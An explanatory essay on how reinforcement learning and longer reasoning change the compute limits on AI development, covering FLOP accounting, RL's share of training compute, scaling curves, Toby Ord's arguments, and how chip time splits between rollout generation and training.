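# How reinforcement learning and inference-heavy scaling change the limits on AI compute

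## Three uses of AI chips and what it means for a constraint to bind

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It works in tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training sets the weights. Developers then run the model to produce new tokens, which is called inference no matter who reads the output.

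Both jobs use the same specialised processors, AI chips, which do enormous numbers of simple sums in parallel. Engineers count the work in FLOP (floating-point operations, each one an addition or a multiplication) and loosely call the capacity to do it "compute". Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Newer chips do several times that, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same stated peak speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, and two chips with the same rating can differ a lot in how fast their memory feeds the processor, which matters a great deal for producing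 tokens.

Most of the calculations need only two rules of thumb. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, because the chips must also calculate how to change each weight.

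### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

Pretraining means training a model to predict the next token over a very large fixed body of data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 4 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, and the cluster needed 27 megawatts of installed power. At peak speed those chips could have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so around 40% of their capacity went into useful arithmetic, which is normal for a large pretraining run. All 16,000 chips worked on a single set of weights and had to combine their results at every update. The largest training run on public record, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

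In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the developer changes the weights to favour what scored well. The environment is the setting in which the model acts, and a rollout is one complete attempt, including all its tokens and tool calls. The trainer is the set of chips that turns scored rollouts into updated weights.

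According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, each RL step for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion weights, used 64 problems. The model tried each problem 8 times, so 90 steps produced 46,080 rollouts. At roughly 10,000 tokens per rollout, an average Epoch AI read off a graph, the model wrote about 460 million tokens. The whole RL stage used around 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining compute. Frontier developers run RL on a far larger scale but use the same loop. The model first has to write its own training material through inference, whereas pretraining starts from existing text.

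Serving is inference for customers and other outside users. Suppose someone sends a model the size of Llama 3.1 a document of 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens back. At 2 FLOP per weight for each token, that takes 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about seven seconds of one H100 at peak speed. Some 5.5 billion such requests take as much arithmetic as the model's entire pretraining run, and OpenAI alone has around a billion users. In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim said that people had for years under-reported how the cost of running models grows with their size, as the cost of training does.

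The request gets dearer still if the model reasons at length before it answers. Test-time compute is the name for compute that goes into such reasoning, or into repeated tries at the same question. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model, there is a neat example from AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one try per problem o1 averaged 74%. A majority vote over 64 tries raised that to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 tries with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. So the first nine points cost 64 times the tokens and the next ten cost about 16 times more again. (The way of choosing the answer changed too, so compute may not deserve all the credit for the second gain.)

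### What the chips do and what the work is for

"Half of the compute goes to inference" can mean two different things. It may describe what the chips are doing, i.e. generating tokens as opposed to updating weights. Or it may describe whom the work is for, with "inference" as shorthand for serving customers and everything else under research and development. The two divisions cut across each other:

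| Work | What the chips do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Update weights | Research and development |
| RL: the trainer | Update weights | Research and development |
| RL: rollouts | Generate tokens | Research and development |
| The company's own coding and research agents | Generate tokens | Research and development |
| Answering a customer | Generate tokens | Customers |
| Tuning a model on a customer's data | Update weights | Customers |

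Most published figures divide compute by purpose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), for instance, puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half research and development and half inference, where inference means serving customers. This split doesn't show how many of the chips were generating tokens. Suppose a company divides its chips evenly between the two purposes, and that rollouts and internal agents, which also generate tokens, use three-fifths of the research half (an invented number). Serving customers then uses 50% of the chips, while generating tokens uses 80%.

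Dividing chip use by function suits questions about memory and network links, since a rollout and a customer's request put much the same load on a chip. For questions about the budget, it is more useful to divide by purpose, because only the customer's request brings in revenue.

Some compute is hard to classify. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models on their own clouds, and OpenAI shares in some of the revenue without controlling the chips. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's own figures exclude this compute, and that including Microsoft's part could add around 25%, and at most 50%, to OpenAI's total.

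### When a constraint binds

Suppose a lab has two inputs to its RL, chips and tasks. One chip-hour produces 10 rollouts. One task is good for 100 rollouts, after which the model solves it every time and has nothing more to learn from it. The lab owns 1,000 tasks. Then:

useful rollouts = the smaller of (10 × chip-hours) and (100 × tasks)

With 6,000 chip-hours, the lab gets 60,000 useful rollouts. One more chip-hour would add 10 rollouts and one more task would add none, so chips are the binding constraint. At 10,000 chip-hours, the lab reaches 100,000 rollouts, the most its tasks can support. If it buys another 5,000 chip-hours, the total stays at 100,000. Tasks are then the binding constraint, because one more task would add 100 rollouts and one more chip-hour would add none.

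A constraint binds if relaxing it, with everything else fixed, would allow more training or better models. Economists call the gain from one extra unit of an input its shadow price, which Tovey (2020), in *Linear Optimization and Duality*, describes as what the user would be willing to pay for that unit. In course notes from Stanford, Van Roy and Mason give the example of a factory that makes cars and trucks. Extra capacity to assemble either vehicle has a shadow price of zero, while one percent more capacity raises profit by $0.092 million for engine assembly and $0.681 million for metal stamping. More than one constraint can therefore bind at once, and relaxing some brings a larger gain than relaxing others. A shadow price holds only while the same constraints bind, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a very large expansion.

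Each input, taken alone, sets a ceiling on how much training is possible. A change loosens a constraint if it raises that ceiling and tightens it if it lowers the ceiling. Suppose rollouts grow longer at the lab with 15,000 chip-hours and 1,000 tasks, so that a chip-hour yields 5 rollouts instead of 10. The ceiling from chips falls from 150,000 rollouts to 75,000, and chips bind again. The task constraint no longer binds, but it hasn't loosened. Its ceiling is still 100,000 rollouts, and it will bind again once the lab buys enough chips.

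In practice, labs can reuse old tasks with diminishing returns or have a model write new ones, so an extra chip is rarely worth exactly nothing. But a company's spending is some evidence of which constraint binds. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI estimates is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Anthropic probably wouldn't have agreed to this unless it was short of chips.

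### How the question arose

Until late 2024 the debate about limits was mostly about pretraining. A developer that wanted a better model needed a bigger run, and a bigger run needed more chips, power and text, with networks fast enough to keep all the chips in step. Keeping everything at one site was the simplest way to do that. In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could go on growing about fourfold a year through 2030, and worked out a separate ceiling for each input, much as in the toy example:

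| Input | Largest training run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Network links between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation (the "latency wall") | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were likely to be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably bind first and chip manufacturing second. It mostly leaves out inference, except to subtract the chips that are serving customers and so can't be used for training.

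A month later OpenAI released an early version of o1. According to OpenAI, the model's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning per question. Both of its charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute, as in pretraining. But this was a second route to better models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to the new kind of training rather than to a large increase in training compute. OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on scaling the approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but did not say what they were or whether they were less restrictive.

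### The rival claims

The optimistic case starts with where chips can be located. Chips used for pretraining have to share results at every update, whereas two rollouts of the same model can run a continent apart without exchanging anything while they run. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes inference as naturally suited to distributed power. If RL consists mainly of rollouts, developers could use many modest sites instead of one enormous one, and the limit on power at a single campus would matter much less. Data might also become less of a constraint, since a model that writes its own training material does not depend on the stock of human text. Serving models earns money, so developers could pay for more of their chips out of sales and rely less on investors. For China, chips too weak for frontier pretraining might still be good at generating tokens, in which case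 American export controls designed with pretraining in mind would be less effective.

Generating tokens, by contrast, depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, perhaps the most binding constraint on chip production as of late 2025. RL also replaces one data problem with another, because it needs tasks that are hard enough for a model to learn from and that a grader can score. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or generate enough varied tasks. RL rollouts also compete with customer use for the same chips.

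That competition would be worse in a general shortage. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand estimate is less certain because it relies on proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. Supply may also be growing faster than estimated. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a finding from November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, though even the 4.6-fold growth is less than half the estimated growth in demand.

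The shift may change less than either camp expects. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers training and inference together and judges that both can keep growing on trend to 2030. It names chips and energy as the supply bottlenecks that are credible threats, and these were already the main concerns before o1.

The most pessimistic claim is that RL training itself scales poorly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to show that a developer typically needs 10,000 times more RL training compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. He argues that increases of that size were possible only because RL started from a very low base, so most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which takes extra compute every time someone uses the model.

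## How much compute reinforcement learning takes and what it buys

Ord's pessimism depends on how much compute RL already uses compared with pretraining, and on how much another tenfold increase in RL compute would improve performance. Developers publish little about either.

### RL's share of training compute

Until autumn 2024 most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The later stages go by the name of post-training, and RL is the part that has since grown. The firmest figure comes from R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give its RL as 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Evidence for other models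 is patchier:

| Model | RL compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% of pretraining | Epoch AI's estimate from published settings |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining | DeepSeek's own chip-hours |
| o3 | Probably under 20% of pretraining | Epoch AI's estimate |
| o1 | Less than a tenth of o3's | OpenAI's own ratio, without absolute numbers |
| Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining | xAI's launch chart, as Ord reads it |

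Together, the o1 and o3 rows imply that o1's RL used less than 2% as much compute as its pretraining. The Grok 4 row would imply about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL, six times the compute of Llama 3.1's whole pretraining run, but it relies on a bar in a launch video, which is much weaker evidence than a technical report. Rollouts use less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does, so RL's share of compute is larger when measured in chip-hours than in FLOP.

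GPT-5 isn't in the table because Epoch AI gives only a hypothetical example for it. In the example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. Epoch AI reckons that with the newer RL methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would have performed as well. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did.

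Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't apply the same methods at GPT-4.5's scale because RL needs many trial experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training tasks, which take time to make. In its account, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and did as much as it could with a smaller model. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company. If it is right, the price of the final run was not what stopped OpenAI from doing more RL.

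While RL was tiny, scaling it up cost almost nothing. If RL takes r times as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r):

| RL relative to pretraining, before | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 3.75% | 1.3 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could increase compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected the trend to last not much more than another year. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. There seems to be no public estimate of RL's share of training compute for any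 closed frontier model of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say whether those models have passed parity.

The best evidence on how much training compute should go to RL comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on chess puzzles with a reward of 1 for a perfect solution and 0 for anything else. They tried many splits of the compute budget between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. A weakly pretrained model gained little from RL, even with more of it. Once a model had enough pretraining, it was best to put more of any additional compute into RL.

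They also fitted a formula to these runs and used it to predict the best split for budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP. The best RL share again rose with the budget. Grok 4 used about half a million times more compute than the largest of these budgets, so the upward trend is more believable at that scale than any specific percentage. The trend suggests that using a large share of a large budget for RL can be sensible, even if RL scales less well than pretraining once did.

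### The ScaleRL curve and its ceiling

Pretraining has well-tested formulas that predict from small runs how good a large one will be. Khatri and colleagues wanted the same for RL. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the fraction of attempts it got right, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. An S-shaped curve fitted best:

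R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, so a lower C_mid means faster learning. B sets how steep the curve is.

In the longest run, B was about 1.7. With that value, a run has made 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 76% at twice C_mid, and 98% at ten times C_mid. The next tenfold increase in compute can add only the last 2%.

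The forecasts held up well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run, excluding the noisy beginning, and got a ceiling of 0.645. The second half of the run followed the curve closely and levelled off near 0.65. They repeated a smaller run three times, found that the fitted ceilings differed little, and took 0.02 as the margin of error. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, where they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. When they fitted a power law, the usual shape for pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours, the ceiling came out at 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem on every attempt.

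Still, these extrapolations cover only a factor of two or three, on a small model. Grok 4's cluster of 200,000 chips could get through 100,000 chip-hours in half an hour. Shen and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell where a run's ceiling is until the run comes close to saturation. Of the chess models they trained with RL, only the smallest had runs long enough to fit the full curve. A frontier lab may have to use a good part of its RL budget before it can tell how much the rest will improve the model.

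For a lab near the ceiling, more compute for the same run barely improves performance. Chips are no longer the limiting factor, and the lab needs to change something else. The equation assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so changing either can bring a new ceiling. Scout passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute the small model used. Letting rollouts run to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but eventually raised the ceiling, and larger batches of problems did the same. Even a small numerical fix, doing the model's last layer of calculations at higher precision, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling.

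Some of these remedies, especially longer rollouts, take a lot of compute themselves. Running more parallel rollouts per problem helps only up to a point. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number rises with the compute budget and then levels off. New tasks can also raise the ceiling, if the lab can get them.

Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that lead at small compute budgets end up with lower performance ceilings, so a small test can favor the wrong method. They recommend choosing a method for its ceiling first and its speed second. This is sensible advice for anyone with enough compute for runs long enough to show the difference.

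### Better training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor in that RL has changed its weights and it writes far more tokens before it answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effects of these changes using a pair of Anthropic models. He guessed, reasonably, that Anthropic trained the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users call Sonnet 3.6.

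Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line through the points. He then looked at how far Sonnet 3.6 fell below the line at its own, much lower, token count. That gap is the gain from RL with the amount of reasoning held fixed. He attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
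|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems the longest reasoning took about 30 times as many tokens, and so cost about 30 times as much per question.

Epoch AI had found a roughly even split for the same pair of models. It credited training with whatever Sonnet 3.7 gained when its extended thinking was off. But even then Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as Sonnet 3.6, so some of that gain came from extra tokens, and Ord's method corrects for this. (The two analyses also use different yardsticks. Ord counts percentage points, while Epoch AI asks how much more pretraining would have produced the same score.)

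Ord's correction seems right, but his conclusion, "82% from longer reasoning", depends on what "from" means. RL taught the model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the 28 points on MATH needed both the training and the tokens, and one could credit either. The 82% figure is therefore fairly arbitrary as a statement about what caused the improvement. It is much better as a statement about cost, because anyone who wants those 28 points has to pay for the tokens every time.

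### The two slopes

Ord's other argument, about further growth in RL, uses OpenAI's two charts for o1, each of which covers a hundredfold range of compute. Increasing reasoning compute a hundredfold raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take another hundredfold increase in RL compute, or 10,000 times more in total.

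A later OpenAI chart gives some support to this pattern. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, from early in o1's training to the end of o3's. With ten times as much RL compute as o1, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, so the extra RL had about the same effect as three times more reasoning. Ord finds the same factor of three between o3 and GPT-5, and says this fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did, so the comparison doesn't confirm the pattern.

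The slope is much less certain than the direction. As far as Ord knows, OpenAI has published RL training curves for only one kind of benchmark, and they cover only its own models. The ScaleRL curve looks very different. With B at 1.7, a run needs about five times as much compute to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. The two results may still be compatible. Khatri and colleagues followed one small model on problems much like those it had trained on, and it soon neared its maximum performance. Ord's line spans two generations of models and may include the compute needed to raise that maximum repeatedly.

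Ord links the poor slope to the fact that a model learns less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from RL as from pretraining. But a constant inefficiency, however large, only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency worsens as training goes on, which could happen if rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more updates, so each tenfold increase in compute yields half as much progress as it would with rollouts of constant length. If this explanation is right, developers could improve the slope by keeping rollouts short, but they would give up the long reasoning that makes RL useful.

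Ord's most dramatic estimate is that RL would have to grow a millionfold to match one jump between GPT generations. He takes from two earlier studies, one of them on board games, the estimate that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference, and combines it with his own ratio. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, a millionfold increase is plainly unaffordable. But an error in either ratio is magnified over so many factors of ten that it would be unwise to plan around the figure.

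### Replies, and the evidence of 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of this but argues that the data on RL scaling are thin and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer disappears in one and a half to just over two years. But the same study finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has needed more expensive models. People who are content with last year's performance can soon get it cheaply, but Ord's worry still applies to those who always want the best available, because they keep paying for long reasoning.

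*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues against counting tokens without considering the size of the task. Suppose a model does an hour's work for $2, and its successor does a ten-hour job for $20. The successor uses ten times the compute per task but costs the same fraction of a human worker's pay. Redwood would call this unsustainable inference scaling only if that fraction rose. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The distinction is useful, but the accompanying charts use made-up numbers, so how much recent progress was of each kind is still unknown. Even if the fraction stays the same, the successor in the example needs ten times the chip time per task, which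 matters if chips are scarce.

The results from 2026 support Ord in one respect, since longer reasoning still improves performance a great deal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger token budgets and repeated submissions. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line).

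The same work also finds that tests at a fixed budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do. Ord's decomposition measures the benefit of RL at the old model's short length, so it would miss part of that benefit if a better-trained model's lead grows when it can reason for longer.

In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL, and they saw the same pattern in a smaller check with a language model trained on mathematics. This suggests that the return on RL doesn't have one fixed slope, so returns measured on the base models of 2024 may be a poor guide to RL on better ones. RL also reduced the inference compute needed to solve puzzles. In the larger chess models, it kept improving the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt but hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts,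 so the gain was mostly in needing fewer attempts. On hard puzzles, however, RL sometimes brought out correct moves to which the model had given a probability below 5%, and it also strengthened some wrong moves.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the growth of RL. This makes it seem unlikely that RL contributed little, but it doesn't settle how much of the gain came from long reasoning, which arrived at the same time. The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's earlier comparison of reasoning models with their predecessors found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked.

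The best-supported claim is that much of the benefit of RL so far arrives only when the model writes more tokens, so a developer that scales up RL should expect each use to cost more. The public evidence doesn't establish that RL is nearly exhausted.

### When to pay in training and when to pay per use

A developer can often improve a model by using more compute either once, in training, or on every task. Suppose its model took 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and 10²⁵ FLOP of RL. The model uses 100 billion weights for each token and writes 10,000 tokens per task. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, one task takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

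By Ord's exchange rate, the developer can get the same improvement from ten times as much RL or from three times as many tokens. The extra RL takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP once, while the longer reasoning adds 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to every task, so the two options use equal compute at 22.5 billion tasks.

If a specialist model for research mathematicians does 10 million tasks before its developer retires it, longer reasoning adds a total of 4 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a two-thousandth of the compute the extra RL would take, so the developer should clearly choose longer reasoning. For a popular assistant that does a billion tasks a day, longer reasoning would use as much compute as the extra RL by day 23, and 16 times as much after a year.

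The answer for the popular assistant changes as RL grows, because each further factor of ten costs ten times as much and still saves only a threefold increase in tokens:

| RL compute | Extra training (FLOP) | Tasks to break even | Time at a billion tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 22.5 billion | 23 days |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 225 billion | 7 months |
| 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 2.25 trillion | 6 years |

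A model is likely to be obsolete well before six years have passed. So if Ord's rate is right, even the developer with a billion tasks a day should eventually stop adding RL and use longer reasoning instead, and its need for chips will then grow with the number of users and tasks.

The result is sensitive to how many tokens a given increase in RL is worth. If better methods made a tenfold increase in RL worth a tenfold increase in tokens, the first break-even point would fall from 22.5 billion tasks to 5 billion, and the last from six years to 500 days.

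Labs can also spend additional compute on pretraining. By the estimate Ord borrows, ten times more pretraining is worth about 30 times more inference. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in either takes the same additional 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Pretraining then appears to be a much better use of compute, though its advantage is reduced because a bigger model takes more compute to run for every token and a longer pretraining run needs text that may not exist. The remaining advantage is a reason to expect labs to return to larger pretraining runs once RL no longer takes comparatively little compute. Epoch AI predicted such a return when it wrote that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

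## Where the chip-hours and the calendar time go in a reinforcement-learning run

An RL run repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps. Generating the rollouts usually takes most of the chip time in a step. The step's duration depends heavily on how long the longest rollout takes, which extra chips do little to shorten.

### One step of training

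A step begins with the model making several attempts at each task in a batch. Each attempt gets a score, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Khatri and colleagues normally used 48 maths problems with 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each, for a total of 768 rollouts per step.

The trainer can't do much with raw scores, because a right answer to an easy problem deserves less credit than a right answer to a hard one. It needs a baseline, i.e. an estimate of how well the model was likely to do. Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train a second model to predict this. Group-relative methods do without the second model. The best known of them, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem:

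advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The trainer changes the weights to make the tokens in the 4 successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the other 12 less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, including those in useless detours on the way to a right answer. A clipping rule limits how far one update can push the probabilities.

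Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. This can be quick within one cluster. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's RL system, reports 2.3 seconds for a model with 405 billion weights.

If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Khatri and colleagues drop such groups from the update. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 19% of groups. At 95% the figure is 44%, and at 99% it is 85%. So unless the lab keeps finding harder problems, it wastes more of its rollouts as the model improves.

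### Counting FLOP and chip-hours

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6, so generation is 25% of the arithmetic if the trainer uses every rollout once. Grading adds almost nothing when a short program does it. Some methods also run each rollout through other models before the update. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes an RL system from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, reports that all such preparation takes only 7.3% of the time per step.

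The split in chip-hours is very different, because a chip that generates tokens one at a time spends most of its time fetching data from memory. Suppose, for illustration, that the chips achieve 5% of their peak speed in generation and 40% in the update. For each weight and token, generation then takes as much chip time as 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 FLOP would at peak speed, and the update takes as much as 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15. Generation's share of the chip-hours is therefore 40 ÷ 55, or about 73%.

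Discarded rollouts raise it further, since the lab pays to generate them but not to train on them:

| Rollouts the trainer uses | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 73% |
| Half | 40% | 84% |
| A quarter | 57% | 91% |
| A tenth | 77% | 96% |

The most detailed public measurements are for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says that the RL run for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model used 20 machines to generate rollouts and 8 to train, and that the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data. The trainer's busy time was therefore equivalent to 2 machines running full time, compared with 20 machines for generation. The report gives the ratio as about 5 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with its machine counts. Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured electricity use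 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) and found that generation took 87% of the energy used in this model's final post-training stages.

The share varies considerably across other systems. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the Chinese company Meituan's RL system, cites a range of 50–80% of step time from earlier work.

| Set-up | What the figure measures | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
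| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Chips assigned | 71% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Chips assigned, without the trainer's idle time | 91% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Energy in final post-training | 87% |
| Synchronous reasoning runs, in Sheng and colleagues | Time per step | Up to 83% |
| Earlier systems, in Hu and colleagues | Time per step | 50–80% |
| LlamaRL, 405 billion weights | Chips assigned | 50% |

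LlamaRL's share is probably low because its rollouts were short, since a whole step took only a minute. Its generating chips also ran a compressed 8-bit copy of the model. At the high end, Gage (2025) claims in *Maximizing generation efficiency during RL training*, a post on an investment firm's blog, that at many top labs as much as 90% of the chips in an RL run generate rollouts. He gives no source, though the figure is close to the Olmo figures.

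By a rough estimate, only about 0.5% of the arithmetic capacity of Olmo's generating chips went into tokens that the model then trained on, a tenth of the illustrative 5%. Morrison and colleagues report that the trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, and generating that many with a 32-billion-weight model takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their energy figures, at about 600 watts per chip, imply some 68,000 chip-hours of generation, enough for 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP at peak speed. Rollouts that the lab generated and never used may partly explain why the share is so low.

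The final run also uses a small share of the chip-hours. RL for the whole Olmo 3 family took about 1.4 million chip-hours, and more than 90% of them went into experiments and failed runs.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In a synchronous system, the trainer waits until the whole batch is complete, then updates the weights before the next batch starts. Each step therefore lasts as long as its longest rollout, and rollouts vary widely in length. Sheng and colleagues found that in some tasks the longest 1% were at least ten times as long as the median. Tool use adds to the variation because a call to a code sandbox can take much longer when the sandbox is busy.

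Hu and colleagues measured the waste by comparing the average rollout in a batch with the longest. At step 100 of one run, the longest had 30,720 tokens and the average 3,536. If every rollout had its own slot on a chip and tokens came at a constant rate, the average slot would be idle 88.5% of the time (1 − 3,536 ÷ 30,720). The idle share was about 74% at step 20, so it grew as the model learned to write longer answers.

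Adding chips does little to speed up the slowest rollouts. The model generates each rollout's tokens one after another, and Sheng and colleagues found that giving each copy of the model more chips only slightly reduced the time per token. A chip also takes almost as long per token with 8 rollouts left as with 64, so the remaining rollouts barely speed up when the others finish.

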